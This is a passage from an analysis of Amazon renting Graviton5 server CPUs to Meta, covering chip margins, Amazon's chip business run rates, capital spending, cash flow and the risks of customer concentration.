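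Zuckerberg said those offers were well above what Meta had paid, but he expected a higher profit margin from selling AI services than from selling the underlying computing. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit. Li added that the option to sell some would help pay for new data centres while letting Meta keep computing for when it needed it. On this account, Meta had a use for its "excess" capacity and would sell some only when a customer offered more than Meta expected to earn by using it.

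Timing could also explain why a company rents and sells computing at the same time. A large data centre may open before the products that will use it are ready, while an older product in another region is short of servers. Zuckerberg mentioned the long delay between investing in a data centre and getting any value from it, though he didn't say this was why Meta might have computing to sell.

On 29 July, Zuckerberg was still describing direct sales of computing as a possibility. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Meta had launched such a service or signed a lease with Anthropic.

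## What does Amazon gain from the deal?

Amazon gains a very large customer for a chip it designs itself, so no profit on the processor goes to AMD or Intel. At the earlier estimate of about $3.3 billion a year, Meta's payments would be less than 2% of AWS's revenue but a noticeable addition to Amazon's chip business. But Amazon has to pay for the servers when it is already spending more cash than it brings in.

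### Who gets the chip supplier's margin?

Annapurna Labs designs Graviton, TSMC manufactures it, and AWS puts it in servers and rents them out. In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Andy Jassy rather than to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account, outside AWS.

When AWS buys a processor from AMD or Intel, the price covers manufacturing, design costs and the supplier's profit. With Graviton, Amazon still pays TSMC to make the chip, Arm for the core design and its own engineers, but it avoids paying the processor supplier's profit.

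Any saving AWS makes on a processor is a smaller percentage of the cost of the whole server. To use invented prices, suppose AWS could buy a server CPU for $10,000, or have a similar one made for $4,000 and spend another $1,500 per chip on design and royalties. Having it made would save $4,500, or 45%. If the memory and the rest of the server cost $20,000 per chip, the total would fall from $30,000 to $25,500, or by only 15%.

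Meta's order also helps Amazon because designing a chip costs about the same however many Amazon makes. If Graviton5 cost $500 million to design (another invented figure), the design cost would be $2,500 per chip for 200,000 chips and $500 per chip for a million. Another 208,000 chips for Meta would therefore make every other Graviton5 slightly cheaper.

Amazon can keep the saving or pass it on through lower rental prices, and Jassy says it does both. On the October earnings call, he said Amazon's own chips gave customers better price performance and were "more cost-effective for ourselves because we own it" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He also said Graviton and Trainium had saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to a Chinese translation of the call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

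The $2 billion in customer savings is roughly consistent with Amazon's other claims. In July its chip business was earning at least $25 billion a year, or $6.25 billion a quarter. Without the savings, customers would have paid about $8.25 billion, so they saved about 24%. Amazon advertises 30% to 40% better price performance for Graviton, which would make the same work 23% to 29% cheaper. However, Amazon may well have calculated the savings from its price-performance claims, in which case the match isn't evidence for either.

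The independent newsletter writer nikhs (2026) argues that Amazon can keep more of the saving when customers buy a finished service, such as Bedrock, and never choose a chip. This approach, which nikhs calls "the old Graviton playbook", fits the Meta deal poorly. Meta chose the processor itself and could have bought from several other suppliers, so it was in a strong position to demand a low price.

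### Could Amazon have rented the cores to someone else?

Amazon probably could have rented many of these cores to other customers. Two customers had already asked for all of its Graviton capacity. In July, Jassy said Amazon wouldn't be able to meet all its demand in 2026, and he expected the same in 2027, according to CRN. He was talking about AWS as a whole, so his comments don't show how many more Graviton cores customers wanted.

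When capacity is short, Amazon's gain from a contract is the difference between the rent and what other customers would have paid for the same cores. Smaller customers would probably have paid more per core than Meta does. But Amazon would have had to find thousands of them to fill tens of millions of cores, and many could have left at short notice. Meta's commitment lets Amazon order chips and build servers with much less risk that they will go unused.

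AWS earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion on third-quarter sales of $46 billion, a margin of 39%. At that margin, $3.3 billion a year from Meta would produce about $1.3 billion in annual profit. Meta's discount probably makes the margin on this deal lower, unless the savings from using Amazon's own chip make up for it.

### How large is Amazon's chip business?

Amazon reports the size of its chip business as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

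| Date in 2026 | Chips that Amazon counted | Annual run rate |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trainium and Graviton | Over $10 billion |
| April | Graviton, Trainium and Nitro | Over $20 billion |
| July | "Chips business" | Over $25 billion |
| October | "Chips business" | No dollar figure |

Amazon said in April that the business had grown by nearly 40% in the first quarter, so it didn't really double between February and April. At that growth rate, a run rate of $20 billion would have been about $14 billion one quarter earlier, but Amazon had reported only "over $10 billion" in February. The addition of Nitro may explain most of the gap, or the February figure may have been a very cautious minimum.

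The $25 billion chip figure that Amazon (2026) announced in July was about 15% of AWS's revenue. Meta's $3.3 billion a year would be about 13% of that $25 billion, but the July figure can have included little of it, since Graviton5 had gone on general sale only in June. In October, Jassy said the chip business was still growing at a triple-digit percentage rate from a year earlier, meaning it had at least doubled, but gave no new total.

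### Why did Jassy say it would be worth $50 billion?

In his April letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that the $20 billion figure understated the chip business because Amazon earned money from the chips only through EC2, AWS's service for renting servers. He estimated that the business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it were a separate company that sold the chips it produced that year to AWS and others.

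A company that sells a chip records the whole price as revenue on delivery, while AWS records rent over the chip's life. The difference in annual revenue is large for a business that is growing quickly. Suppose Amazon made chips worth $10 billion one year, $20 billion the next and $50 billion in the third, and earned a quarter of each chip's sale price in rent every year. In the third year, selling that year's chips would bring in $50 billion, while renting out all three years' chips would bring in a quarter of $80 billion, or $20 billion.

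These figures are chosen to match Jassy's totals, because Amazon hasn't published how it calculated those totals. With these figures, renting isn't necessarily a worse business than selling. Each chip would earn 125% of its sale price over five years, though Amazon would have to pay for electricity and a building during that time.

Jassy's $50 billion figure is a fair way to compare Amazon with Nvidia or AMD, but it isn't money Amazon receives. AWS would be the main buyer, and sales within Amazon don't add to the company's revenue. The total also depends on the prices Amazon assumes AWS would pay. Jassy used the comparison to rank Amazon's chip business among the world's top three in data-centre chips, "as best as we can tell".

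### What is known about Graviton alone?

Amazon has given no separate revenue figure for Graviton in these reports. 98% of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use the chip, but a customer that rents a single Graviton server presumably counts the same as Meta in that figure.

According to the reports, customers' advance spending commitments for Graviton almost tripled in the second quarter, when Amazon announced the Meta deal. A $10 billion contract could account for the whole increase if earlier commitments came to about $5 billion. If they were much smaller, a contract of that size would have more than tripled the total. Amazon also said that Graviton5 was growing nearly twice as fast as Graviton4 had.

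In October, Jassy said commitments for Graviton and Trainium had each grown more than 20-fold in a year. Actual use of Graviton may have grown much less, because many customers rent servers by the hour without a commitment, and a few long contracts could multiply a small total. The Trainium figure is easier to interpret because Amazon said in April that Trainium commitments exceeded $225 billion. Meta's Graviton contract would be only about 4% of that amount.

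Demand for older Graviton chips may be better news for Amazon. Jassy said the backlog of orders for them had doubled in a quarter, even after Graviton5 went on sale. AWS expects servers to last five or six years, so it earns more from each one if customers still want it after newer chips arrive.

### What the Meta deal does for AWS

On the April earnings call, Jassy used the Meta deal to argue that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said on the same call that the company saw a "strong correlation" between the two, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Jassy did not give the deal's price or the exact number of cores.

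Amazon usually says that customers want to run AI models close to the data and applications they already keep in AWS, and then need CPUs there too. But Meta runs many of its models in its own data centres. The deal suggests that Amazon can sell CPU time even to companies that do most of their AI work elsewhere, which would give Graviton a larger market than AWS's existing AI customers.

Amazon may already have gained more business from Meta. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed Meta first among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements since July. It gave no details, so the agreement could involve more Graviton cores or a different service.

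### Will Amazon sell its chips to other data centres?

Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside AWS, but it hasn't announced any such plan for Graviton.

Jassy became more definite during the year about selling Amazon's chips to other companies. In his April letter, he wrote that Amazon might sell them racks of "our chips", which could have included Graviton. When an analyst asked about Trainium later that month, he said there was a good chance of selling racks within a couple of years. Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, reports that in July Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centres that Amazon doesn't operate. Chen describes this as the first such indication, but Jassy had raised the possibility in April.

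In October, Jassy said Amazon intended to make Trainium available outside AWS "late in 2027". EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon named no customers and gave no price or system specifications.

Xie and colleagues, who are analysts, argue that other chip companies charge such large markups that Amazon could sell Graviton for less and still make a good profit. They also see a big opportunity to sell Graviton5 to outside customers. This is plausible given the shortage of server CPUs, and a chip business with its own profit and loss account has an obvious reason to look for buyers besides AWS.

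Selling chips would also help Amazon's cash flow, and Meta would be a natural customer. The buyer would pay on delivery or soon after, and would provide the building and electricity.

But Amazon would give up years of rent on every chip it sold. It would also lose an advantage over other cloud providers, which can't offer Graviton now. Supply is another obstacle. On the April call, Jassy said Amazon had to decide how to divide its limited supply of Trainium between cloud customers and buyers of racks. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to start outside sales to TSMC's manufacturing capacity. Amazon would face a similar choice with Graviton as long as AWS can rent out nearly every core it gets.

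### Can Amazon afford to grow this fast?

Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AWS. In July, Amazon raised its planned spending from $200 billion because of higher memory costs, Fortune reported.

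Amazon may spend more than the $220 billion it forecast for 2026. Its capital expenditure was $43.2 billion in the first quarter, about $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth. Either spending will fall sharply that quarter or Amazon will exceed its forecast. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year earlier. But the company spent even more on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Free cash flow had been minus $7.6 billion in the twelve months to June, and plus $14.8 billion in the twelve months to the previous September. Amazon borrowed $67 billion in long-term debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours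 trading when it published its results in October.

Jassy's defence is that Amazon pays for land, buildings and servers 6 to 24 months before customers start paying for them. The Meta deal is a small example. If each chip and its share of a server cost Amazon $25,500, as in the example above, 208,000 of them would cost $5.3 billion, or 2.4% of the year's capital expenditure. If Meta pays $16,000 a year per chip and running each one costs $2,000 a year, Amazon would recover the cost of the hardware in a little under two years. Including the wait before Meta starts paying, that could take two to four years, even before counting the cost of buildings.

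Memory prices could change that result. If memory added $10,000 to each chip's share of the server cost, Amazon would need about two and a half years of rent to recover the money. Amazon would bear the extra cost if it had already agreed on a fixed price with Meta.

Jassy says Amazon's free cash flow will recover once revenue grows faster than capital expenditure. That hasn't happened yet, as capital expenditure is set to rise 72% in 2026, while AWS's revenue grew 39% in the third quarter. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in 2027. If it grows 40%, Amazon would have to keep capital expenditure below about $308 billion that year to meet his condition.

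### What if the largest customers leave?

AWS had $578 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of September. Jassy says this work comes from many customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed more than $100 billion by April. Unless AWS has already billed much of that, the two companies account for roughly a third or more of the total. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and most of Amazon's $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter came from that investment. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose a customer and much of the value of its stake.

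Meta reduces this dependence slightly. It has a large advertising business to pay its bills, though its own free cash flow was negative in the third quarter. The greater risk is that Meta won't need Amazon for long. It already has other CPU suppliers, and it is building data centres that could hold many more of their chips.

If Meta left after three years, the servers would still have two or three years of use left. Amazon could rent them to other companies more easily than specialised AI hardware, because Graviton is a general-purpose chip. Orders for older Graviton chips have doubled, which suggests that Amazon would find customers if the shortage continued. But Meta is most likely to leave when CPUs are plentiful and cheap, which is also when Amazon would have the most trouble renting out tens of millions of cores.
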